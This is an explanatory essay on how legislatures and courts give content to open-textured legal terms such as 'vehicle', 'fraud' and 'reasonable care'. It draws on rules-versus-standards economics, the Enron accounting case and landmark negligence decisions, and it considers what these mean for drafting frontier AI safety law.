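# How legislatures and courts share the work of defining terms such as fraud and negligence, and what this means for AI safety law

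## Open-textured terms and the institutions that give them meaning

A legislature that wants safer roads can order drivers not to exceed 55 miles per hour, or it can order them to drive with reasonable care. If it sets a speed limit, it decides almost everything in advance, and a police officer only has to measure the car's speed with a radar gun. If it requires reasonable care, it leaves most of the decision to a judge or jury, who ask after a crash what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. They might have to decide whether 50 was too fast in that fog, or whether the driver should have seen the child behind the parked van. Until then the driver has to guess what the law requires, though the guess is usually easy.

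Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to take care a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether officials give the law its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. He points out that a law's level of detail is a separate matter. Most countries use both a rule and a standard on the same road. Timothy Endicott's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Law and Language*, explains that people drive badly in too many ways for any one measurement to cover them all.

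When legislatures write a word such as "fraud", "negligence" or "reasonable" into a statute, they must decide whether to define it themselves or leave it to the courts. This question and most of the good thinking about it long predate computers. It has become pressing again because legislators are now writing laws for frontier models, the most capable general AI models, before anyone has seen most of the harms those laws are meant to prevent.

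### Open texture, from cats to parks

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 while attacking the theory that a sentence means whatever would verify it. Suppose you say there is a cat next door, and you confirm it by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. If it then swelled to a gigantic size, or died and came back to life, past use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was one, because nobody had such a creature in mind. Waismann thought the same could happen to "gold" if chemists found a metal that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation.

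In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. They also quote an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn that is closer to a lawyer's concerns. The word "mother" had never been vague, but once one woman could supply the egg, another carry the pregnancy and a third raise the child, it became fruitless to ask which of them was the real mother. Speakers had to stretch the word or coin new ones.

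Many philosophers would say that "gold" is not open-textured, arguing that scientists can discover what gold really is. This exception is little help to legislatures, since scientists won't discover what a vehicle really is, let alone reasonable care.

H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, brought the idea into law. His example, from a 1958 essay, is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly out. What about a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car, an aeroplane? Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces the example to a real case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a stolen aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a federal statute. (It held that it was not.)

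Better drafting could not settle every case under the park rule in advance, as Hart (1961) explains in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully settled what they want. The council that banned cars chose quiet over the convenience of motorists, but it never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When the toy car comes up, someone has to weigh the two, and the rule's aim becomes a little more definite. If the council instead permanently defined "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a motor, it would still be deciding about the toy car, but "in the dark", as Hart puts it, without considering the interests at stake.

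Law is still predictable in most situations. Most people, for example, keep their cars out of parks without needing a judge to interpret the rule. Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, who he thought had spent so long on difficult appeals that they mistook them for the whole of law. Some realists did recognize that such cases are unusual. Schauer quotes one of them, Karl Llewellyn, as saying that litigated cases bear roughly the same relation to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life.

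Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought nobody could say whether a rule against vehicles in the park keeps it out without asking what the rule was for. He concluded that words alone never fix even the core of a rule's meaning. That seems too strong, given how many people follow rules whose purposes they have never considered. But the example does show that a court may still have something to decide when a rule's wording is plain.

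English judges faced a more mundane version of the problem in *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that Parliament wanted, among other things, to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels could damage whether or not they carried anything. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" meant in English, but they differed over how far to pursue Parliament's purpose when a man's criminal liability depended on it. Under a statute that taxed vehicles, a court might well have decided that the same coop was not one.

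Scholars still disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by open texture. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men described different phenomena, and Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law must have any open texture beyond that of the language it is written in. The dispute makes little difference to someone drafting a statute, because on either view cases will arise that nobody foresaw and that the words do not settle.

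Three other troubles with words are easy to confuse with open texture, and a drafter has to treat each differently:

- **Ambiguity.** A word has two separate meanings, as "bank" does. The drafter picks one and rewrites the sentence.
- **Ordinary vagueness.** A tyre goes bald gradually, and no single molecule of lost rubber makes the difference. The legislature can fix a minimum tread depth in millimetres and be done with it. Waismann's point was that open texture has no such cure, because nobody yet knows where the gap will appear.
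- **Contested values.** People can agree on every fact of a familiar case and still disagree about whether the outcome was fair. The philosopher W.B. Gallie called concepts such as justice and fairness "essentially contested".

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, groups vague, evolving and contested norms as "normative open texture". Grouping them hides a difference that matters to legislators. Waiting helps with unforeseen cases, because the facts become known, but it does much less to resolve disagreement about how much safety is worth. "Reasonable care" has both problems and is also vague in borderline cases.

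### Define, borrow or leave open

A legislature can do three things with a term. It can define it, as the UK Parliament in effect did when it set value added tax at 20 per cent, which judges cannot lower even if they think a lower rate would be fairer. It can borrow a term that already has a legal meaning. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of "domicile", which lawyers use instead of loose words like "home" because other statutes already define it. Or the legislature can leave the term open and let someone else decide what counts as "reasonable", "fair" or "unconscionable". Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, treat such open terms as a deliberate way for legislators to give courts discretion over individual cases.

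Some undefined terms already have a settled meaning, though, because courts presume that a legislature using an established legal term intends its established meaning. The best-known American statement of this presumption is *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for scrap, and prosecutors charged him with converting government property. He said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The Supreme Court held that when Congress borrows a term of art, it presumably adopts the ideas lawyers already attach to it. Congress's silence about guilty intent therefore did not remove the long-standing requirement that prosecutors prove it.

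The same practice extends beyond single words. *Notes to Law and Language* (Endicott, 2021) describes a legislature that creates a new crime in a country whose criminal law already has a general defence of necessity. The defence applies to the new crime even if the legislature never mentioned it. So the 55 mph limit, which looked complete, may have an unwritten exception for a driver fleeing a flood.

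The number of undefined terms in a bill is therefore a poor measure of how much the bill leaves to judges, though critics sometimes use it as one. Legislators who write "fraud" without defining it adopt several centuries of court decisions about fraud, even if they gave it no thought, unless they say otherwise. A newly coined phrase has no such case law, so a judge has to interpret it using ordinary English and the apparent purpose of the statute.

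### Who decides, and how the decisions add up

The legislature chooses the words in advance and for everyone. A judge decides what the words require as a matter of law. In an American negligence trial, the jury then usually decides whether the defendant met the standard. It normally gives no reasons, and its verdict sets no precedent. An agency, like a legislature, can make rules in advance. Hart describes statutes that impose a very general requirement on an industry, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave an expert body to specify what that means for each trade. The agency can consult the industry first, and the legislature can hold back penalties until the detailed rules exist. A court, by contrast, tends to specify what reasonable care required only after a company has failed to take it.

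Precedent keeps this from being endless improvisation. Lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones, so each ruling on a standard makes it a little more definite. Only the legal ground for a decision (the *ratio decidendi*) is binding, not the judge's passing remarks, and lawyers often argue about which is which because judges do not label them. A later court can also narrow a precedent by finding a relevant difference in the new case, or widen it by dropping a restriction that earlier judges had assumed. Hart still thought English courts had produced a great many rules as definite as any in a statute. After *Garner v Burr*, for example, a farmer with an iron-wheeled coop knew how the law applied to it. But if nobody sues or prosecutes under a standard, it stays about as indefinite as it was when the legislature passed it.

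Hart thought that judges make law when they decide what a law means in cases its text did not settle, and he compared this work to the rule-making that legislatures delegate to agencies. Ronald Dworkin, his most influential critic, replied that there is virtually always a right answer already, which the judge finds by working out what best fits and justifies the community's legal practice as a whole. If Hart is right, some people bear liabilities that nobody had fixed when they acted. Under the vagueness doctrine, American courts will strike down a law that leaves too much unsettled. The two theories have nearly the same implication for a legislature drafting a statute, because under either one a judge has the last word on hard cases unless the legislature amends the statute.

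Civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, start from comprehensive codes and have no formal rule that precedent binds. But these codes also contain "general clauses", which legislators deliberately leave imprecise and which refer to things like good faith, fairness or public policy. Section 242 of the German Civil Code requires a debtor to perform as good faith demands but does not specify what it demands. Judges may not refuse to rule on the ground that the law is unclear, so decisions accumulate, and Linna and Linna note that a consistent line of them from the higher courts carries great persuasive weight. German lawyers therefore read cases to learn what good faith requires, much as English lawyers do for reasonable care.

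## Why legislatures leave terms undefined

The best-developed explanation is that leaving a term undefined saves legislatures work. Kaplow argued that a rule usually takes more work to create than a standard, because officials have to research the problem and settle the details before anyone acts. A standard is easier to write but harder to use, because people who want to obey it must work out what it requires, sometimes with a lawyer's help, and a court has to do similar work when it judges what they did.

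A simplified version of the argument needs only four numbers. Let R be the cost of writing the rule and S the cost of writing the standard. Let r and s be the cost of interpreting or applying each of them once. After n applications the rule has cost R + rn in total, and the standard has cost S + sn. The totals are equal when

n* = (R − S) / (s − r)

and beyond that number the rule is cheaper. Suppose a rule on storing chemicals would cost $10 million to write and $100 per use, while a standard would cost $1 million to write and $1,000 per use. Then n* is $9 million divided by $900, or 10,000 applications.

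| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.1 million | $2 million |
| 10,000 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 1,000,000 | $110 million | $1,001 million |

In this model, an application is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and most applications never reach a court. The model therefore implies that detailed rules suit traffic law, which motorists apply every day, while standards suit strange accidents that happen once a decade.

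The break-even point rises if courts make the standard clearer. If early precedents cut the cost of each use from $1,000 to $190, the rule would need about 100,000 applications to break even. The formula counts only legal costs, so a standard that everyone ignored would appear inexpensive in the table. Kaplow also considered behaviour, since people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

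The legislature does the work of writing the law, while companies, citizens and courts do most of the work of following and applying it. A legislature that is short of time will therefore be tempted to choose standards even where rules would take less work overall.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, doubts that a standard leads to more careful treatment of each case than a rule does. Tax codes and safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax or what precautions were appropriate, and nobody commissions many expert studies for an ordinary negligence case. He also points out that a standard can work almost like a rule. If everyone expects courts to rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances is nearly as clear as a list of banned chemicals.

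Legislatures can also choose something in between. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, treat the amount of detail, d, as something a legislature can turn up or down. It should choose d to maximize

n·V(d) − F(d) − n·C(d)

where V is the law's value each time someone applies it, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of each application in court. Extra detail raises V, because it gives people better guidance, and lowers C, but it also makes the law more expensive to write. The legislature should keep adding detail until the next provision would cost as much to write as it would save and improve over all its future uses. Frequent use therefore justifies more detail. Rapid change justifies less, and so does difficulty in getting the parties to agree.

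Fon and Parisi compared these predictions with the French, Italian and German civil codes of 1804, 1865 and 1900. They found that the large differences in detail between areas of law fitted the model well. But three codes are a small sample, and a model with this many variables could fit many patterns.

### What companies know and lawmakers don't

In Kaplow's model, a lawmaker can learn the cost of precautions by paying for research. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) assume instead that only the regulated companies know it. Their main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but the bank that holds it gets none of that benefit, so no bank will hold enough voluntarily. Some banks could comply cheaply and others could not, but the regulator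 must set one requirement for all of them.

Suppose high capital at a bank is worth $10 million to everyone else, and costs the bank $6 million if it is a low-cost bank or $16 million if it is a high-cost one. A rule requiring high capital then produces a net gain of $4 million for each low-cost bank and a net loss of $6 million for each high-cost bank. The regulator has to guess what share of banks are low-cost, and should adopt the rule only if it thinks the share is more than 60 per cent.

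Under a standard, the regulator tells the banks to take due care and watches what they do. Their choices give it some idea of how many can comply cheaply. It then sets the requirement, and any bank that falls short has to catch up, which costs more than complying at the start would have. Banks that did more than it requires have wasted money. Kotowski and colleagues show that a standard does relatively well when the regulator is very unsure about compliance costs and when banks can correct their mistakes cheaply.

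This works best with many small banks, because none of them can affect the outcome by pretending. A single large bank could affect it by deliberately choosing low capital, knowing that a later correction would be so expensive that the regulator would no longer think it worth demanding. In that case, the regulator would have done better to commit to a rule first.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so Kaplow's model suggests that AI safety law should be a standard, while Kotowski and colleagues give a reason to make it a rule. The reason for a rule seems more important. In the simple formula, a standard can save at most R − S, the difference in drafting costs, and a few million dollars is very little compared with the harms such a law is meant to prevent. If a developer released a model with weak safeguards and thousands of businesses came to depend on it, a regulator might well hesitate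 to announce that the law had required much more expensive safeguards all along.

The model describes regulators better than courts. Kotowski and colleagues imagine an official who surveys a whole industry and sets one threshold for everyone. A court has only the parties in front of it, usually after an accident, though it may hear evidence about what other companies do.

In principle, a lawmaker could avoid the guessing. A tax on low capital, set anywhere between $6 million and $16 million, would lead the low-cost banks to comply and the high-cost banks to pay the tax. Liability for the full harm could have the same effect by making each company weigh its own costs. But Kotowski and colleagues note that liability fails if the harm is more than the company could ever pay for.

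### Lines that people can step round

A precise definition tells people who want to evade a law exactly how far they can go. The usual example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron did a lot of business with special-purpose entities, which are legally separate companies or partnerships that exist for particular deals. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's own board, sets out when a company could treat such an entity as independent and keep the entity's debts off its own balance sheet. An outside owner had to control the entity, invest an amount equal to at least 3 per cent of its assets, and keep that money at risk throughout.

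Enron's managers could see from the test how little outside money they needed. Powers and colleagues concluded that many of the most significant deals were apparently designed to improve the financial statements, without any genuine business purpose or transfer of risk.

But Enron also failed the test. In 1997 it wanted to buy out the California public employees' pension fund, its partner in a joint venture, and it needed a new partner to keep the venture's debt off its books. It chose Chewco, a partnership run by an Enron employee. Enron's auditor, Andersen, saw about $11.4 million in Chewco that seemed to come from an unrelated bank. According to Hart Energy, a trade publisher, Andersen later learned that Enron had arranged cash collateral for half of this supposed equity, so the bank had only half the necessary amount at risk. When Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and one other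 partnership, it added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing the correction.

In *Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and Accounting*, Bratton (2003) rejects the popular story that Enron cynically followed bad rules. He argues that it violated both rules and standards, and that the fault lay with the auditor who failed to enforce them. This is a good reason not to treat Enron as a simple case of a company using loopholes, but it doesn't show that the 3 per cent test was sound. At a 2003 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a speaker complained that in one case only a technical violation had brought Enron's accounting outside the rules. A slightly more careful company could have hidden much the same debts lawfully. But the precise number also made the violation easy to prove, because once the collateral came to light, nobody could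 argue that half of 3 per cent was enough.

Congress asked the SEC, the US securities regulator, to study whether accounting should rely more on principles. In 2003 the SEC's staff recommended that each accounting standard state its objective, give enough detail to be usable, and avoid percentage tests, because people can arrange to pass them while evading the standard's purpose. The staff also rejected principles with no supporting detail, because these would give accountants too little guidance, make companies' accounts harder to compare and probably lead to more disputes.

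Bratton was less hopeful about principles. Auditors depended on the goodwill of the managers whose accounts they checked, so he expected them to bend any principle in the managers' favour. He thought rules, though flawed, were the best choice until someone fixed those incentives. This objection has less force against courts, since the defendant doesn't choose or pay the judge. But a court may not consider a company's conduct for years, if ever, and until then the company's own staff decide what the standard requires.

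Tax legislators often combine detailed rules with a broad standard, a general anti-avoidance rule that lets the authorities cancel a scheme's tax advantage even if the scheme satisfies every detailed provision. The United Kingdom's version, enacted in 2013, covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Parliament did not want advisers to be able to calculate exactly where that begins, and they can't. Courts have often kept "fraud" open for a similar reason. The risk of evasion is a strong reason to include an open-ended backstop, but it is no reason to leave every other term in the statute open.

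### Rules that go out of date

A legislature would struggle to write lasting definitions even if everyone obeyed them in good faith. Suppose it bans factories from releasing forty listed chemicals into rivers, and a chemist then invents a forty-first. Factories can release the new chemical until the legislature amends the list. If the statute had simply banned releases of "hazardous" substances, a court could apply the ban to the new chemical. Fon and Parisi credit Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) with the point that detailed rules are more likely to become obsolete.

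The argument for leaving terms undefined is weaker when a statute is easy to amend. The UK Parliament passes a finance act in most years and can change tax rates each time, so it hardly matters if a rate goes out of date. A legislature can also let an agency maintain a list, such as one of regulated chemicals. Open wording is most valuable when neither amendment nor delegation is practical, for example because the coalition that passed the statute has fallen apart and nobody dares to reopen it. Even then, courts can update a standard only after someone notices a harm, such as dead fish, and brings a case.

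AI is changing about as fast as anything legislators have tried to regulate, which is one of the better reasons for leaving terms in AI safety law open, though it may be a temporary one. Fon and Parisi expect that as a new area of law becomes established, people will apply it more often and its subject will become more stable, and both changes favour more detailed laws. This suggests that a legislature acting early should use general terms and expect to replace some of them later.

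### Compromise and blame

Legislators may also leave a term undefined because they understand the question but can't agree on the answer. In Fon and Parisi's model, the need for parties to bargain makes every additional detail harder to add. The SEC's staff similarly noticed that accounting standard setters can agree on a principle faster than on a highly detailed rule. Legislators who disagree about how much employers should spend on safety can all vote for "reasonable" precautions, with each side hoping that the courts will adopt its view.

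The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a well-documented example. In 1990, Congress passed a bill that expressly applied some of its provisions to cases already under way, and President George H.W. Bush vetoed it. The compromise that became law a year later contained no such clear instruction. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim damages under the new act for sexual harassment that had happened before Congress passed it. The Court thought it highly probable that Congress, having failed to settle the question, had left it to the courts. Congress knew that cases were under way, so the omission was not due to a lack of foresight.

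An undefined term also lets legislators take credit for a law while judges take the blame for deciding who loses under it. This surely happens, but it is hard to prove in a given case, because legislators dodging blame may write the same words as legislators sensibly deferring to experts. Bratton's account of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 in response to the accounting scandals, shows the difficulty. He found that its drafters became more hesitant as the subject became more controversial. They ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms periodically, and required only that the partners on an audit rotate. They did not even order a study of everyday audit practice, which had just failed badly. Bratton says one could infer that the drafters mainly wanted to look active, but he also offers the kinder explanation that such questions were the job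 of the expert oversight board they had created.

Leaving a term undefined to secure agreement may still be better than passing no law. But the need for agreement is a worse reason to leave it undefined than uncertainty about the future, because waiting helps much more with missing facts than with disagreements about values. Courts also have fewer ways than legislatures to find out what the public would accept.

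### Where precise definitions work

Legislators who disagree can still write precise laws, though. They fight about tax as bitterly as about almost anything, yet they enact tax rates as exact percentages. Numbers can make compromise easier. A party that wants a rate of 15 per cent and a party that wants 25 can settle on 20, but two theories of fairness have no obvious halfway point.

Legislatures do well to define speed limits, tax rates and age limits precisely. People apply these laws very often and can easily check compliance, so rules are the better choice under Kaplow's model. The mistakes that result are also tolerable. Some seventeen-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than some adults, but a voting age of 18 only delays their vote briefly. Letting officials assess each voter's judgment would be much worse. Several southern American states once required people registering to vote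 to show that they understood the state constitution, and registrars used their discretion to turn away Black voters.

These laws also differ from the 3 per cent test in what happens when people try to do just enough to comply. A driver who slows to 54 to avoid a ticket has done what the legislature wanted, and a seventeen-year-old can't change her date of birth. But a company that finds exactly 3 per cent of outside equity may have done very little to make its partnership independent. A legislature can safely define a term precisely when obeying the definition to the letter would achieve most of what it wants. It should be more cautious when the definition only roughly tracks what it cares about and companies can meet it with little effort.

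Both situations can arise within one statute. A legislature can state an income tax rate in one line but need hundreds of pages, and perhaps an anti-avoidance rule, to define income. Long rules are less of a problem when people need to learn only the parts that affect them. Kaplow gives the example of detailed rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers can ignore these rules, and the few companies that regularly carry such materials will learn them. Frontier developers are likewise few and can afford lawyers, so complexity would be a weak objection to a detailed AI safety law. The stronger objection is that nobody yet knows what many of the details should be.

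Courts may later change a legislature's choice between precise rules and general standards. Llewellyn expected judges to move from rigid rules towards open-ended balancing of interests, while the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes expected them to turn general standards into increasingly detailed rules. *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (Johnston, 1991) presents an economic model of judge-made law in which the law alternates between rules and balancing tests indefinitely.

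## How courts gave negligence its content

Judges have sometimes turned the negligence standard into fixed rules and sometimes made it flexible again, mostly without help from legislatures. Farmers, tugboat owners and makers of ginger beer all have to take reasonable care, but no legislature ever worked out in advance what that means for each of them.

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things, which lawyers call elements, so carelessness alone is not enough. A driver who shuts his eyes on an empty road has been careless, but if he hits nothing, nobody can sue him.

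| Element | Question | Who usually decides in an American trial |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Did the defendant have to take care to protect people like the claimant? | The judge |
| Breach | Did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would have? | The jury |
| Causation | Did the breach lead to the harm, and could the defendant have foreseen harm of that kind? | The jury, within limits that the judge sets |
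| Damage | What did the claimant lose, and what is it worth? | The jury, though the judge decides which kinds of loss count |

A judge can also decide breach instead of the jury if reasonable people could give only one answer. In England, judges now decide all four elements in nearly every case, but they shared that work with juries when the important early cases arose. Because jury verdicts set no precedent, the law on duty has become much more detailed than the law on breach.

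### Whose idea of care?

In 1835 a Shropshire man named Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to two cottages owned by his neighbour Vaughan. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove that this stack might. He had insured the stack and replied that "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through it, which may have increased the danger. The stack burst into flames, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

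Menlove's lawyer argued in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) that the jury should have asked only whether his client had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If so, the lawyer said, Menlove should not have to pay for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". He also argued that the care of "a prudent man" was too uncertain a test to apply, much as people complain about "reasonable care" today. He had some good evidence for this, because courts had recently been giving up the same test for people who took bills of exchange (written orders to pay money, which merchants passed from hand to hand). Patteson, the judge who had just used the test to instruct Menlove's jury, was one of those who had called it unintelligible in the bills of exchange cases.

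Chief Justice Tindal rejected the argument. He said that a test based on each person's own judgment would vary as much as the length of each person's foot, whereas juries had always been able to decide whether somebody had taken the care of a prudent man. This made the standard objective, so a foolish defendant has to be as careful as a sensible one.

Tindal's reply is only half convincing. Juries had always reached answers, but that doesn't show that two juries would have reached the same one. Menlove's case could not test this because it was too easy. Another judge remarked that every witness had given evidence of gross negligence.

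### Who is my neighbour?

Menlove had reason to think of Vaughan's cottages because they stood within reach of the flames. Courts found it much harder to decide whether a manufacturer had to think of a stranger who might use its product months later, and for most of the nineteenth century they held that it did not. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a man was injured when a badly built carriage broke down, and the court held that he could not sue because he had no contract with the defendant. One judge warned that if courts extended liability even one step beyond the contract, they would have no reason to stop there.

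Courts did make exceptions for things that were dangerous in themselves, such as loaded guns, and for things the seller knew to be defective. In 1869 a court allowed a claim by a woman whose husband had bought her a harmful hairwash. But other judges disliked that decision, and in 1929 a Scottish court rejected a claim about a mouse in a bottle.

According to May Donoghue, a friend bought her a ginger beer at a café in Paisley in August 1928, and she drank some of it before a decomposed snail floated out of the dark glass bottle. She had no contract with anybody because she had bought nothing, but she sued the manufacturer for £500. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the manufacturer had owed her a duty of care.

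Lord Atkin asked what all the cases on the list of exceptions had in common, rather than simply adding sealed drinks to it. He answered that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours. By neighbours he meant people "so closely and directly affected" by the act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. This test is far less exact than "55 miles per hour", since it explains one open-textured term with several others. But later judges could apply it to any new relationship, instead of looking for the nearest match in a list of landlords, tenants, salesmen and customers.

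Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, repeated the old warning: "If one step, why not fifty?" He thought that if the maker of ginger beer owed this duty, so did the builder of a house. He believed judges could apply existing principles to new conditions but could not add new principles. Lord Macmillan, in the majority, wrote that "the categories of negligence are never closed."

Buckmaster was right that the principle would extend beyond ginger beer. Dilworth (2022), in *The snail that never was*, counts several hundred thousand claimants in the ninety years that followed. Whether this makes the decision a mistake depends on how many of them deserved to win. But Buckmaster had also identified a real problem, because manufacturers who had relied on the old cases now faced a liability that they did not have under those cases.

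Atkin warned that judges who state the law more broadly than a case requires may leave out something essential, and he said that only the actual decision should carry authority. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether his neighbour passage was ever binding, but it became the foundation of the modern law because later judges found it useful.

### How much care is enough?

Atkin's test identifies the people whom a defendant must protect, but not how much care the defendant must take. Learned Hand, an American federal judge, made the best-known attempt to answer that second question in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew carelessly adjusted the ropes of the barge *Anna C* in New York harbour. The barge broke loose, drifted into a tanker whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had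 been ashore for 21 hours and made up a story to explain his absence. The court had to decide whether that absence was negligent, which would reduce what the barge's owner could recover.

Hand went through about a century of decisions on unattended vessels and concluded that they contained no general rule. He thought he could see why. How much care an owner should take depends on the probability P that the vessel will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

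B < P × L

Suppose a café owner can salt her front steps on an icy morning for $10, counting her time. If she doesn't, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a customer will slip and suffer a $20,000 injury, an expected loss of $20. Salt would prevent three-quarters of such falls, saving $15 on average. That is more than the salting costs, so she is negligent if she leaves the steps bare. Now suppose she could also pay someone $60 to stand at the steps all morning and help people up. Only $5 of expected loss remains after salting, so the formula doesn't require her to hire the helper. The useful comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and the harm it would prevent.

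The formula is better understood as a list of what to weigh than as a way to calculate the result, because P is hard to estimate. If the chance of a fall were 1 in 4,000, the salt would save only $3.75 and the owner would not need to use it, but nobody has measured the chance of a fall on her particular steps. Hand did not put numbers on his variables either. He observed that the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and wartime crews were in a hurry, and he held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in those conditions. American juries rarely hear the formula, and judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

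*Carroll Towing* also illustrates causation. If the bargeman had been aboard, the tug's crew would probably have ignored him, so his absence did not cause the collision, and the barge's owner could recover all of the collision damage. But he would have noticed the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

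In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) had already held that a company is not necessarily careful enough just because it does what everyone else in the business does. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather and met a gale off New Jersey, where two of the barges sank. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater after receiving a weather forecast by radio. The two tugs had no working radios. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, even though a reliable set cost little and forecasts went out twice a day.

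Hand agreed that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. He did not need to go that far, because some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. In *Carroll Towing* he even left open whether custom should decide if a barge needs someone aboard at night.

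In practice, custom counts for more against a defendant than in its favour. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, American courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. A company that does follow them has a good argument, but it can still lose if the whole industry has been careless. (Doctors have traditionally been an exception, because courts have let the profession's own practice set the standard.)

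### Stop, get out and look

When the same situation keeps coming up, a court might decide to announce a fixed answer. Holmes, by then a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, tried this with railway crossings. Nathan Goodman was driving his truck across a track in daylight at five or six miles an hour when a train going at least sixty hit and killed him. A building beside the line had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail, which left him roughly two and a half seconds before he reached it. His widow sued, and the jury found in her favour.

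The railway argued that Goodman had been careless himself. Courts had long held claimants to the same standard as defendants. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), the judge told the jury that a man who had ridden hard into an obstruction should lose if a rider using "reasonable and ordinary care" could have avoided it. In most American states in the 1920s, a victim whose own negligence contributed to the accident recovered nothing.

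In *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a verdict for the widow of a driver killed by a train. Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though stopping and looking would usually be enough. He thought juries should no longer decide the question once a court could state a clear standard of conduct. The decision turned the standard that juries had applied into something close to a rule.

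The *Goodman* rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing where parked boxcars hid the main line. According to *Torts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, he stopped ten or fifteen feet from the nearest track, looked and listened as well as he could, and drove on. A train hit him. The lower courts relied on *Goodman* and ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

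In *Pokora v. Wabash* (1934) the Supreme Court sent the question back to the jury. Cardozo pointed out that whatever Pokora saw on foot might be out of date by the time he had climbed back into the truck and driven forward. If that takes fifteen seconds, a train as fast as the one that killed Goodman covers a quarter of a mile. Holmes's rule could thus be useless at the blind crossings it was made for. Cardozo still allowed judges to set fixed standards, but he thought they must take them from "the facts of life" and impose one only if breaking it is so plainly negligent that no sensible person could disagree. A driver who crosses without looking at all would presumably still be found negligent.

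Holmes had a reasonable aim, since drivers and railways would both have benefited from knowing in advance what care the law required. But he was wrong to derive a national rule from one accident. A court learns about the crossing in the case before it and very little about the thousands of others, and nobody in Goodman's case had much reason to investigate how drivers could best cross safely elsewhere. One rule that hardened and then softened is too little evidence to confirm Johnston's model, in which this alternation continues forever, but it shows that a hardened rule can soften quickly.

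### Borrowing rules from statutes

Courts can more safely give a standard fixed content by borrowing a rule that a legislature has already made. If a driver does 70 mph in a 55 mph zone and hits a pedestrian, the court need not ask how fast a reasonable person would have gone. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish the breach of duty. American states differ over how much weight to give the violation. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts treat it as powerful, and sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence. The claimant still has to prove that the speeding caused the injury.

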